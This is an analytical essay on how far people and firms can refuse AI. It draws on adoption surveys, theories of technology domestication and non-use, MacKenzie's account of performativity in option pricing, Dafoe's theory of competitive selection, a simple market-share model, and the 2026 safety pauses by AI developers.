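Families can set their own terms for a technology as they adopt it. In 1992 the media scholars Roger Silverstone, Eric Hirsch and David Morley described how households "domesticate" a device such as a television in four phases. The household acquires the device (appropriation), gives it a place in the home (objectification), fits it into daily routines (incorporation), and uses it to show outsiders something about itself, for example by talking about what its members watched (conversion). A family adopting a chatbot might let a child ask it to explain homework but not to write it.

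Domestication gives people control only over what they bring home. Nobody domesticates the software that ranks their job application.

Sally Wyatt's *Non-Users Also Matter* (2003) sorts people who don't use the internet into four groups. Resisters have never used it because they don't want to, while rejecters used it and gave it up by choice. The excluded have never been able to get access, and the expelled had access but lost it, perhaps because they could no longer pay. Only resisters and rejecters are refusing the internet, but usage figures alone don't distinguish the four groups. *Non-user* (Sweidan and Ejercito, 2022) adds that a boycott makes refusal collective because its participants share a political or ethical commitment, though some only reduce their use or stop for a while.

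The job applicant fits none of Wyatt's groups. She may never have opened a chatbot, but the employer's use of an AI system has still affected her life.

### How many people use AI, and how many rely on it

Many more people have tried AI than rely on it. In the UK government's *AI skills for life and work general public survey findings*, 73% of the public had used AI in daily life in the past month, and 36% had used it at work. Verian's *Nearly seven in ten Britons use AI for at least one purpose* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,427 adults, in which 21% used an AI tool at least once a day. An earlier survey, the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI*, found that 23% used generative AI for work every week and nearly half of adults had never used it. These surveys asked different questions, so differences between their results do not measure growth. Verian's poll was conducted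 online, so it excluded people who are offline and probably overstates use.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users. More than 35 million people a week, about 3% of that number, used ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's products for office work and programming, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese report on the announcement. Codex is an AI agent that can carry out a programming task on its own, so the 35 million figure is a rough guide to how many people hand over whole pieces of work to AI, although it leaves out other companies' customers and includes people who check everything.

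No survey directly measures how many people let AI decide for them, and the nearest evidence is on how many use it for advice. Verian found that 21% of British adults used AI for legal, financial or personal advice. Three quarters of these users worried about AI replacing human judgement in critical decisions, so their concern had not stopped them from using it. *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (Duffy, Clark and MacAskill, 2026) found that 15% of the public had asked a chatbot about their health instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service, and 10% had used AI for therapy or wellbeing support instead of a trained professional. These people can still ignore the chatbot's advice, but no professional is there to notice if it is wrong. Many users don't check AI's work either. In a 2026 survey, most students had found errors in it, but fewer than half regularly checked it (Times Higher Education,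 *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content*, 2026).

Businesses have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten workers used some form of AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. A firm counts as a user even if its only AI tool transcribes meetings.

King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use, as popularity starts to wane* (2026) reports that 42% of 2,055 British adults surveyed in June 2026 deliberately limited how much they used AI. The most common reasons were worries about privacy, security and compliance (29%) and a preference for working as they already did (22%). The share who saw more risks than benefits in AI had risen from 48% in October 2023 to 52%. This four-point rise is only slightly larger than chance could produce in samples of this size.

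In *AI*, their report on the survey, Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues (2026) found that members of Generation Z used AI more regularly than older people and were overwhelmingly confident in their ability to use it, but were also more likely to limit their use of it. This is evidence against the common assumption that people hold back because they don't understand AI, and that they will stop holding back once they are familiar with it.

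### Is adoption slow enough to help?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give a different reason to expect limits. In "AI as Normal Technology" (April 2025), they argued that AI's large effects will take decades to arrive, however quickly the technology improves, because organisations and institutions change slowly. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* divide the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor. Early adopters then experiment with the product, and finally organisations, laws and social norms adapt to it.

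They model the last stage on the electrification of factories. Owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners redesigned whole factories around electric power and retrained their workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor restated the argument in September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They distinguish deployment (making a capability available) from diffusion, which depends on who uses it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on a given day. In a survey by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Malpractice claims, professional codes and rules on medical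 devices also discourage doctors from handing decisions to AI.

The figure for thinking models went out of date almost at once. The guide itself reports that their use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to use one. Many people had evidently never picked these models from a menu, rather than rejected them. A supplier can overcome this inertia for hundreds of millions of people with one update, but an update can't remove a hospital's legal liability.

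The guide also argued that ChatGPT's early growth was little evidence of lasting adoption, since growth had slowed sharply after the first 100 million users. The number of users has since grown twelvefold. CTV News reported that OpenAI took longer than it had expected to reach a billion, but it had faced stronger competition, and people who choose a rival's chatbot are still using AI. People's use of AI for delegated work has also grown quickly. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had put Codex's weekly users at just over 2 million. The forecast of slow diffusion therefore looks wrong for personal use but still plausible for organisations, where Eurostat's figures show most firms at an early stage, although a year and a half is too short to test a prediction about decades.

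Even if the prediction is correct, it does little to refute Kulveit and colleagues, who forecast a gradual loss of influence. Factories took decades to electrify, but nearly all eventually did. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, oliviahelens similarly argues that a gradual impact does not show that AI resembles past technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more useful where it identifies barriers that people can choose to keep. They write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to the systems, and they call their thesis a prescription as well as a prediction. A law that holds doctors responsible for their diagnoses gives hospitals a reason to employ doctors with the time and knowledge to make them. Such a law protects human judgement even if every patient likes chatbots.

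### What refusal cannot reach

A consumer's refusal to use AI does not prevent an employer, an insurer or a state from using it. In the King's College London survey, 70% thought that avoiding exposure to AI would be difficult or impossible even if they wanted to. How much refusal achieves depends on whether the person can go elsewhere. A shopper can change shops, and an insurance customer can change insurers if one still employs people to assess claims and says so. Job applicants rarely know which employers use software to reject them, and taxpayers cannot choose a different tax office.

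Refusal also becomes harder when services assume that everyone uses the technology. Some years ago the Oxford Internet Institute's *Understanding low and discontinued Internet use amongst young people in Britain* examined young people who had stopped using the internet or hardly used it. Many were homeless, unemployed or isolated. According to a passage from the research quoted in Downes's summary, their disadvantage grew as services became "digital by default", for example when supermarkets accepted only online job applications. Most of these young people had not refused the internet on principle, but someone who had would have faced the same online form when applying for a supermarket job.

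Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure in culture and call it network effects. They suggest that people might eventually need AI to participate in some parts of culture, much as they now need lawyers to deal with the legal system. Relying on lawyers is less bleak than the situation they use it to illustrate, because a client can dismiss a lawyer, and the lawyer has a legal duty to act in the client's interest. Nothing guarantees that an AI intermediary will have the same duty to its user.

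Narayanan and Kapoor note that in the 1990s people could put off deciding whether to use the internet because computers were expensive and connections slow. New AI features, they say, reach everyone at once, so not using them has become "somewhat of an active choice". People have to make that choice again for each new feature, while others tell them they will be left behind.

### When non-use works

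Refusal has worked best when many people refused the same thing and the seller had an alternative. In the late 1990s many European shoppers did not want food with genetically modified ingredients. Supermarkets could buy conventional soya and maize instead, and the main British chains removed modified ingredients from their own-brand products within about two years. But European farm animals went on eating imported modified soya, because shoppers could not see it and meat labels did not mention it. Consumers may have the same problem with AI. They can avoid a machine-written book if the publisher discloses it, but they will seldom know whether a machine chose which manuscripts the publisher read.

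A small group can succeed, as the striking screenwriters did, if the other side needs it. Doctors have similar power for as long as the law requires their signature, because a hospital can't use a machine to replace a doctor who refuses to approve its diagnosis. Customers have less power, though they got OpenAI to restore an older model for a time because many of them were paying. Even then, they were asking for a favourite AI system back rather than for less AI.

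In Britain, 42% of adults limit their use of AI, but they are not boycotting it and have no common demand. Companies could address the reason they give most often, data privacy, while selling more AI, just as carmakers answered farmers' complaints about price and bad roads. A chatbot that kept its users' data perfectly private would remove that reason without requiring employers to keep people in charge of anything.

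## Is the competitive pressure to adopt AI socially constructed?

Many employers would say that they have no more choice about AI than their staff do, because their rivals will use it if they don't. The disempowerment argument depends on this being true. But people create competitive pressure, at least in part. Firms react to what they expect their rivals to do, and these expectations can change how a whole industry behaves. Firms also compete under laws that determine which costs they bear and which methods they may use.

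### Theories that change what they describe

Performativity is the effect of a theory on its own subject. The term comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who coined the word "performative" for utterances that do something instead of reporting something. For example, a person who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" has made a bet. In 1998 the French sociologist Michel Callon extended the idea to economics, which he argued "performs, shapes and formats the economy, rather than observing how it functions". He used "economics" to mean any activity, academic or not, that aims to understand markets or equip them to work. Jedlička invokes Callon's idea in *Why do we need social singularity?* but does not work through a case.

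Donald MacKenzie, who edited a collection on the social shaping of technology with Judy Wajcman, distinguishes several strengths of performativity in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006). In the weakest form, traders or regulators merely use an economic theory. In a stronger form, their use of it affects what happens. In the strongest, using the theory makes the market more like the theory's description of it. Using a model can also make it less accurate, which MacKenzie calls counterperformativity.

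The strongest form of performativity resembles a self-fulfilling prophecy, such as a run on a sound bank, but MacKenzie wanted a different term because a prophecy works through belief, while a theory built into software and routines can have effects even if its users doubt it or have never heard of it. The phrase also suggests that any false belief will come true if enough people hold it, and he did not think an arbitrary theory could last.

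### The option-pricing formula

MacKenzie's main case concerns options. A call option gives its holder the right to buy an asset, such as a share, at a fixed "strike" price on or before a certain date. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost, and Robert C. Merton published a more rigorous derivation. They reasoned that a trader can reproduce an option's payoff by buying shares partly with borrowed money and adjusting the amounts of both as the share price moves. The option must cost the same as this combination, because otherwise traders could buy the cheaper of the two, sell the more expensive one and make a riskless profit.

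For the simplest call option, the formula is:

C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂)

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

C is the price of the option, S the share price, K the strike price, T the time left, r the riskless interest rate and N the cumulative normal distribution. σ is the share's volatility, or how much its price tends to move. Traders can look up every input except volatility. They can also run the formula backwards from an option's market price to find the "implied" volatility that would justify that price. This provides a test of the formula. Volatility is a property of the share, so all options on one share that expire on the same day should imply the same volatility, whatever their strike price.

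Option prices did not fit the Black-Scholes formula well at first. Black and Scholes tested it on a New York broker's records and found only a rough match, with sellers generally getting better prices than the formula justified. After the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in 1973, Scholes's student Dan Galai found that its early prices were even further from the formula (MacKenzie, *An Equation and Its Worlds*, 2003).

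Within a few years the gap had become too small to matter much. In *Implied Binomial Trees*, Rubinstein (1994) estimated the errors for options on individual shares between 1976 and 1978 at about 2%. He took pairs of options that differed only in strike price and found the volatility that minimized the larger of the formula's two errors. An error of 2% therefore means that the formula mispriced at least one option in the pair by 2% or more, whatever volatility a trader assumed.

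Traders helped to close the gap. Black sold sheets of theoretical prices, and Chicago's market makers, who trade continuously with anyone, used them to find options on the same share that were expensive or cheap relative to each other. They sold the expensive ones and bought the cheap ones, which pushed both prices towards the formula's. The formula also made the exchange respectable. The exchange's lawyer recalled that officials stopped worrying that options were a form of gambling once there was a theory of efficient pricing.

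On 19 October 1987 the S&P 500 index of American shares lost about 20% of its value. If prices moved as the formula assumes, the probability of that day's fall in futures on the index would have been about 1 in 10¹⁶⁰. Afterwards traders paid much more for options that protected them against another crash. For options on the index with strike prices 9% below and 9% above its current level, Rubinstein's measure of error rose from 0.7% in 1986 to 7.0% in 1988 and 15.3% in 1992. (The 2% figure from the 1970s is for options on individual shares, so it does not belong to the same series.)

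MacKenzie thinks this breakdown answers the objection that the formula was correct and traders took a few years to learn it. If that were so, prices should not have later moved away from the formula. This argument is only partly convincing, because the formula may have been a good approximation until traders learned how bad a crash could be.

Other researchers give the formula less credit. Mixon (2009), in *Option markets and implied volatility*, found much the same patterns in option prices from the 1870s as in modern ones, including implied volatilities that varied with the strike price. The main difference was the level of implied volatility. He estimates that traders in the 1870s priced a one-month option on a share with a volatility of 30% as if the volatility were 54%, compared with 36% on a modern exchange. Since implied volatility moved much closer to actual volatility as soon as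 the Chicago exchange opened, Mixon thinks the exchange mattered more than the formula. Brisset (2017), in *On Performativity*, argues that the 1987 crash proves that using the formula never made it true. Sotiropoulos and Rutterford (2014), in *Performativity and Financial Markets*, describe London traders in the late nineteenth century who already hedged and priced options by practical rules.

The formula and the exchange arrived in the same year, so nobody can fully separate their effects. The evidence supports the modest claim that traders who used the formula brought prices closer to it for about a decade, with help from the new exchange and cheaper trading.

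MacKenzie himself argues that a model shapes a market only if it works well enough for the people who use it. He imagines that Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake and published a formula that gave half or double the right price. Even if everyone had adopted it, one side of each trade would have kept losing money, others would have exploited the error, and traders would have dropped the formula.

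### Firms that expect their rivals to automate

Kulveit and colleagues' anticipatory disinvestment is a similar loop. An accountancy firm might need five years to train a graduate to approve a company's accounts. Its partners hear that rivals will soon automate junior work, so they halve their graduate intake. Other firms do the same, and students notice and choose other careers. Five years later, accountants who can approve accounts are scarce and expensive. A partner at another firm who never believed the forecast now finds that an AI system is the cheapest way to get the work done, although human accountants might have been cheaper if firms had kept training them.

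Beliefs about AI can become self-fulfilling more easily than belief in the option formula could. A trader who uses a bad formula starts losing money almost at once, whereas a firm that stops training juniors saves money immediately and may not notice the harm for years. AI also improves partly because investors expect it to and fund the research, whereas wider use doesn't correct a wrong formula.

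Firms could also make their own forecast wrong by acting on it. If AI turns out to need experienced people to catch its mistakes, and firms have all stopped training such people, AI will save them less than they expected. This would be counterperformativity as MacKenzie and Bamford use the term in *Counterperformativity*, where using a model undermines its assumptions.

In IBM's 2025 survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64% agreed that the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. The question covered technology in general, so it is only a rough guide to AI. The executives also reported that only a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the expected return. IBM sells AI services, so it has little reason to exaggerate how many projects fell short.

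Layoffs are harder to interpret, because an employer can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Wyatt calls this justificatory determinism. The firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 1.2 million job cuts in the United States in 2025, of which employers attributed about 55,000 to AI. Even a false attribution can add to the pressure, since rivals and investors may conclude that AI can do the work.

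In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied American payroll records. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by more than a tenth since late 2022, relative to other workers, while their older colleagues had kept their jobs. Anticipatory disinvestment would produce this pattern, but so would AI that did junior work well, and payroll records don't show what employers expected.

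Measured gains from AI were small in the early part of this period. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Markets*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to their pay records and found that chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time on average and had almost no effect on pay or hours. The data end in 2024, before AI agents could reliably finish whole tasks, so they don't show that companies adopting AI now are mistaken. But they suggest that early adopters were motivated more by what they expected AI to become than by gains they had already made.

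Some of those bets failed. The Swedish payments company Klarna largely stopped hiring in 2023 and then announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In 2025 its chief executive conceded that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. It could change course because there were still people to recruit, which would be much harder for accountancy firms that had trained nobody for ten years.

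### Why the pressure still binds

A pressure that people have created can still ruin a firm that ignores it. MacKenzie notes that a piece of paper is money only because people collectively treat it as money. But a shopper who privately stops believing in it still has to pay. Similarly, a Chicago options trader who thought the Black-Scholes formula was nonsense in 1978, and offered very different prices, would have lost money to traders who used it. Once a company's rivals have cut their costs by automating, it will lose customers to them even if the rivals first automated out of panic.

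The pressure to adopt AI depends largely on whether it really lowers rivals' costs. If AI does the job badly, a company that kept its staff will gain customers, and the pressure will ease as others notice. Until then, lenders and shareholders who believe the forecast may still punish that company by charging it more for loans or replacing its managers. If AI does the job far better than people at a tenth of the cost, executives can't remove its advantage by changing their minds. Beliefs matter most when people and AI are closely matched, because a shortage of trained staff or a surge in investment can then determine which is cheaper.

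The constructivist argument has a serious limit. Performativity helps explain why pressure to adopt AI may build before AI's abilities justify it. It is much less help to a firm facing a cheaper and better competitor, though how often competition eliminates such firms is a separate question.

### The rules that decide what firms compete on

Law also creates competitive pressure. Company law lets shareholders replace directors whose companies earn less than they could. Labour law affects how much it costs to dismiss someone. Accounting rules count training as an expense against the current year's profit, but often let companies spread the cost of purchased software over several years. Tax law adds to the governance gap that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because wages bear charges that AI does not. Automation could therefore be profitable for a firm in one country but not for a firm with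 identical staff and software in another.

One such rule, the Federal Reserve's Regulation T, prevented investors from buying shares entirely on credit, although the Black-Scholes formula assumed that they could. Market makers who sold call options needed to hold shares as protection, and the rule made them tie up their own money to do so. Regulators later let them borrow the whole amount as long as they held roughly the number of shares the formula recommended. This change made the formula cheaper to use, which MacKenzie calls "a delightfully direct loop of performativity".

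A rule can also relieve competitive pressure. In 1863, 26 pottery firms in Staffordshire, including Wedgwood, petitioned for a law against practices in their industry that harmed child workers. They wrote that no agreement among manufacturers could end these practices. Marx, who recorded the petition in *Capital*, explained that competition did not allow any of them to limit children's hours voluntarily. In 1864 Parliament extended the Factory Acts to potteries, limiting younger children to about half a day's work, so the firms continued to compete without lengthening those children's hours.

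Competitive pressure is harder to regulate in AI than it was in the potteries, because no single government can bind most of the competitors as one parliament could then, and states also have military rivals. Governments can still reach foreign companies by regulating what those companies sell in their territory, as the EU has done with nudification apps. This does less to protect exporters, because their foreign customers can buy from unrestricted rivals.

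Companies can rarely solve the problem by agreeing among themselves, partly because of competition law. If the main banks in a country agreed to keep human loan officers and share the cost through higher charges, the authorities would probably treat them as a cartel. Economic theory also predicts that each bank would be tempted to let the others bear the cost. MacKenzie found that people are less selfish than the theory assumes, even in finance. The founders of the Chicago options exchange, for example, gave it a good deal of unpaid time. But they did not have to give up a cheaper way of working while a rival kept it.

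Firms and workers usually need a law, a regulator or a trade union to change the terms for everyone at once. American screenwriters did this through their union, whose contract limits the use of AI at all the major studios. A studio that had accepted the same limits alone would have given the others an advantage.

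## When does competition leave little choice?

Scholars who study whole societies over long periods tend to treat technology as a force in history, while those who study a single firm or machine tend not to. Thomas Misa, a historian of technology, described this pattern in 1988 after reviewing work in several fields. He also found differences between disciplines. The philosophers he read were the most enthusiastic determinists. Business historians thought technology had played a determining part in shaping the modern corporation, whereas labour historians described workers who blunted, altered or defeated their managers' plans for new machines. Misa thought the scale of a study mattered as well as its discipline.

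The pattern Misa found comes from his expert reading of the literature, and it does not settle who is right. Broad studies can miss the people who made the decisions, while close studies can miss a slow pressure, as the histories of the bicycle and the machine tool may have done. Scholars may also choose the scale that suits what they already believe.

### Dafoe's theory of competing groups

The political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to reconcile the two camps in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He had started a doctorate at Cornell University, where Trevor Pinch taught, to explain long-run trends in history. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast in February 2025 that he was told there that his question rested on a mistake and that nobody serious held the determinist view. He came to think that "technological determinism" was mostly a critic's term for dismissing other people's claims. He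 used it instead for a family of claims that give more weight than usual to technology's independence from what people want, or to its power to shape society.

In the interview, Dafoe described several views in this family. The easiest to accept is technological politics, in which people build their aims into physical things. Planners gave Paris long straight boulevards partly so that cavalry could reach a riot quickly. Technological momentum means that a system becomes hard to abandon once people have invested money in it, as with American cities laid out for cars. Like Bimber, Dafoe includes unintended consequences. The strongest claim is that technology is autonomous. The French writer Jacques Ellul held that people make choices, but under pressure to choose whatever works best.

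Dafoe thinks constructivists and determinists can each be right depending on the conditions, most importantly the scale of analysis. He compares the dispute to an imaginary science of waves. Some scientists study how wind ripples the water, and others study what happens when they throw in rocks. An eccentric reports that water all over the world rises and falls with the Moon's position. The others would be wrong to dismiss this just because nobody can yet explain how the Moon moves water. But the eccentric still owes them an explanation, since a pattern alone doesn't show what causes it.

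Dafoe's explanation, military-economic adaptationism, resembles natural selection. Groups organise themselves and use technology in different ways (variation). They compete in markets and wars for the resources they need to survive, and some arrangements do better than others (selection). The successful arrangements then spread, because the winners expand at the losers' expense or because other groups copy them to avoid losing. Lynn White, the historian who traced feudalism to the stirrup, wrote that a new device opens a door but does not compel anyone to enter. Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

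Competition leaves plenty of freedom at small scales. Two people who want to build an odd machine need nobody's permission. If they want everyone to use it, they need money, and eventually they run into groups with other plans. Dafoe pictures layers of selection, with psychology and culture near the bottom, economic and military competition above them, and the natural environment at the top. He treats both his own theory and the constructivists' theories as special cases of a broader one, which he calls sociotechnical selectionism. The bicycle fits this broader theory fairly well, since sporting cyclists selected designs by their own standard and no country's survival depended on the result.

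### Japan and the steamships

Dafoe's example of a society that went against what competition rewarded is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868. They brought gunmaking under central control. Dafoe overstates the effect when he says they paid gunsmiths to stop until the skill was lost, since villagers kept matchlock guns to protect their crops. But the shoguns did stay out of the European arms race for over two centuries and kept the samurai at the top of society. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived with steamships, demanded that Japan open its ports, and promised to return the next year with more ships. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration, whose leaders sent people abroad to study Western industry.

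Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, pointed out that Japan had this freedom only because it was an island. On the steppes of Asia, fear of invasion would have ended the experiment much sooner. Dafoe concluded that the choice lasted as long as Western powers left Japan alone.

Japan's case is good evidence that competition can end a choice a society has kept up for generations, but poor evidence of how often that happens, because Dafoe picked it for its clarity. He admits that most cases are messier, since societies also copy neighbours they admire, and they tend to admire the rich and powerful. Perry's ships made industrial weapons hard to refuse, but they did not settle who would govern the country that acquired them, which the Japanese contested for fifteen years.

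Britain's electricity supply is a more ordinary example. The historian Thomas Hughes thought that Britain's many small, local power systems suited its attachment to local government. Parliament legislated for a national grid in 1926, in peacetime, although the First World War had already exposed the weakness of the small systems. Dafoe puts the change later, saying they survived until the Second World War made them too costly. The politicians who created the grid could see what the small systems cost and acted before anything worse happened, without a conqueror forcing them to.

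Dafoe thinks most competitive pressure works through this kind of anticipation. Aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing a series of planes, and governments and firms similarly imagine what rivals might do to them. He borrows the term "vicarious selection" for this. Such anticipation explains why historians who study one decision closely rarely see competition at work, since wars and bankruptcies are rare in any one place.

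It also makes the theory harder to test. A minister who adopts a technology because rivals really would overtake the country behaves like one who has absorbed an ideology of national greatness. Dafoe concedes this methodological problem, and performativity makes it worse. The best evidence would come from groups that ignored the warnings, because if they did fine, the pressure came mostly from people's beliefs.

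Wiblin also doubted that military competition explains much of a country's domestic policy. Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, he argued, so it surely doesn't choose its housing policy for fear of a French invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a great deal, though he thinks warnings about losing ground to an adversary still influence domestic politics.

### How an advantage adds up

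A simple calculation shows what competition needs in order to squeeze out those who abstain. Suppose that firms which keep people in charge of their decisions produce 90% of an industry's output. Firms that let AI decide produce the other 10%, and their output grows 10% a year faster. The numbers are invented. After t years the abstaining firms' share is

s(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/9)(1 + g)^t)

where g is the adopters' growth advantage (here 0.10) and 1/9 is their output at the start divided by the abstainers'. The abstainers still hold about 57% after 20 years, but only 17% after 40. If a rule that binds every firm cuts the advantage to 2%, they hold about 80% after 40 years.

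| Adopters' growth advantage | Abstainers' share after 20 years | After 40 years | Years until abstainers fall to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 86% | 80% | 111 |
| 5% a year | 77% | 56% | 45 |
| 10% a year | 57% | 17% | 23 |
| 20% a year | 19% | under 1% | 12 |

The decline is easy to miss at first. If their competitors have a 10% advantage, the abstainers still have 85% of the market after five years.

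Abstainers can also lose market share without being ruined. If their output grows by 1% a year, they produce about 50% more after 40 years, even though their share has fallen from 90% to 17%. That resembles what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. If the market can't grow, the same fall in share means they have lost more than four fifths of their output, which is much closer to absolute disempowerment.

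The calculation also assumes that adopters keep growing faster for 40 years, but many technologies give a one-off gain. If the 10% advantage lasted ten years and then disappeared, the abstainers would keep about 78% of the market indefinitely. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether AI gives firms a single cut in costs or a lead that keeps widening, and nobody knows yet which it will be.

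Imitation can reduce the abstainers' market share more than the adopters' faster growth does. Suppose the adopters' advantage is still 10%, but firms producing 5% of the abstainers' remaining output also adopt each year. After 20 years the abstainers hold about a tenth of the market instead of 57%. Most of the original abstainers switched because their managers saw the trend, rather than going bankrupt.

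Competition leaves little choice when the advantage is large and lasting, rivalry is intense, copying is easy, no enforceable rule applies to everyone, and enough time passes. If any one of these conditions is missing, some people can hold out, perhaps for a very long time.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI

The advantage that matters for disempowerment is the one AI working alone has over people working with AI. Drago and Mechanize's founders dispute this advantage. It could be tiny in a hospital, where the law holds doctors responsible, and large in share trading or defence against hackers, where waiting for a person to approve each step slows everything down. It will probably grow as AI agents take on longer tasks, but at very different speeds in different industries.

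Competition is also uneven. The economist Chad Syverson reported in 2011 that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top of the productivity range makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom. Competition evidently allows much inefficiency to survive, and schools, councils and family firms face even less competition. *Water Above the Ocean* uses the Amish as an example of people who have held out against modern incentives. Their population even doubles roughly every twenty years, but they live inside a state that protects them. The essay adds that in a feudal age, other societies would have conquered a less efficient one.

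Firms can easily copy a rival's use of AI, because a small business can rent the same model as a bank, and anyone can download an open-weight one. Copying is harder for armies, because a state can buy a chatbot quickly but may still need many years to reorganise its forces around AI. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) studied electricity as a precedent for AI and concluded that such general-purpose technologies change military power broadly but slowly, and favour countries whose industry is already strong in them.

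Common rules exist inside some countries and industries, such as the contract that binds the American film studios, but hardly any bind both the United States and China. Dafoe's later work suggests that he considers this the decisive gap. He told 80,000 Hours that if humanity could coordinate globally, it could limit its use of even imperfectly safe AI to what was prudent, but that rival great powers might still bring about disaster with perfectly obedient AI. *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by Dafoe, Morgan MacInnes and Ben Garfinkel, discusses competitive pressure, technology and the internal structure of states.

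Competition is most likely to leave little choice to the companies that develop the most advanced AI models, because their situation comes closest to meeting all the conditions. Their products improve every few months, they compete for the same customers and researchers, and no law sets a common pace.

### The pauses of 2026

Yet two of the leading developers held back in the autumn of 2026. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had not met OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

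Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous quantity of text. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He might extend the delay if he was dissatisfied with progress on safety by January (CyberScoop, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company also paused general releases of new advanced models so that its safeguards could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

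These decisions refute the simplest version of the competitive argument, in which a company that slows down at all is punished at once. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public only eleven days earlier, raising $81 billion, so it had new investors to worry about. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that its share price rose on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence, but a company afraid of its shareholders would have expected the price to fall.

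They count much less against Dafoe's version, which allows a group to hold out for as long as it has some slack. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A lead of that size gives Anthropic slack, roughly as the sea did for Japan, but it also limits how long a pause can last.

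Readers of that post disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. One wondered whether it had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another defended the company for not stopping altogether. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. The reasoning is sound if the numbers are right, but every developer can make the same argument about itself, and if they all do, nobody stops.

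The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit group of forecasters, used its model of AI progress to estimate how long the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities. The median estimate is only 2 to 3 days, according to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), though Lifland suspects that this is slightly too low. The estimate is so small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

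Anthropic is also trying out a rule to wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that this would matter more, if the company kept it up. It would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four, because the wait would apply again to each new model. Amodei has proposed a law requiring every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. By the same model, that would postpone the two milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months. The estimates are very uncertain, and the project wants a much longer slowdown, so it has a reason to stress how little a short one achieves. Still, the estimated delay is several times longer when the rule binds every developer than when one company adopts it.

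Amodei (2026) seems to agree about the limits of acting alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, and asks for legislation to slow it down. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports that employees of several leading laboratories have signed an open letter, endorsed by Anthropic, asking for the means to pace development. They are in much the same position as the Staffordshire potters who petitioned for a law. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already impose this on American companies with very little preparation. Lifland adds that the American lead over China is far too short for the slowdown he thinks necessary, so the rule would eventually have to be international.

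Amodei also argues that competition can reward caution, which Dafoe's theory allows for but doesn't emphasise. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". This is his account of his own company, and he accepts that the race to the bottom is also real. But skilled researchers are scarce, so those who care about safety can change which firms do well for as long as the firms need them.

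### Delay and change of direction

The disempowerment argument is about whether the companies that buy AI models keep people in charge of company decisions. A pause at a laboratory delays a model but doesn't by itself change that. Somebody has to use the extra time, for example to pass a law or to develop tools that let a manager check an AI system's work as fast as the system produces it.

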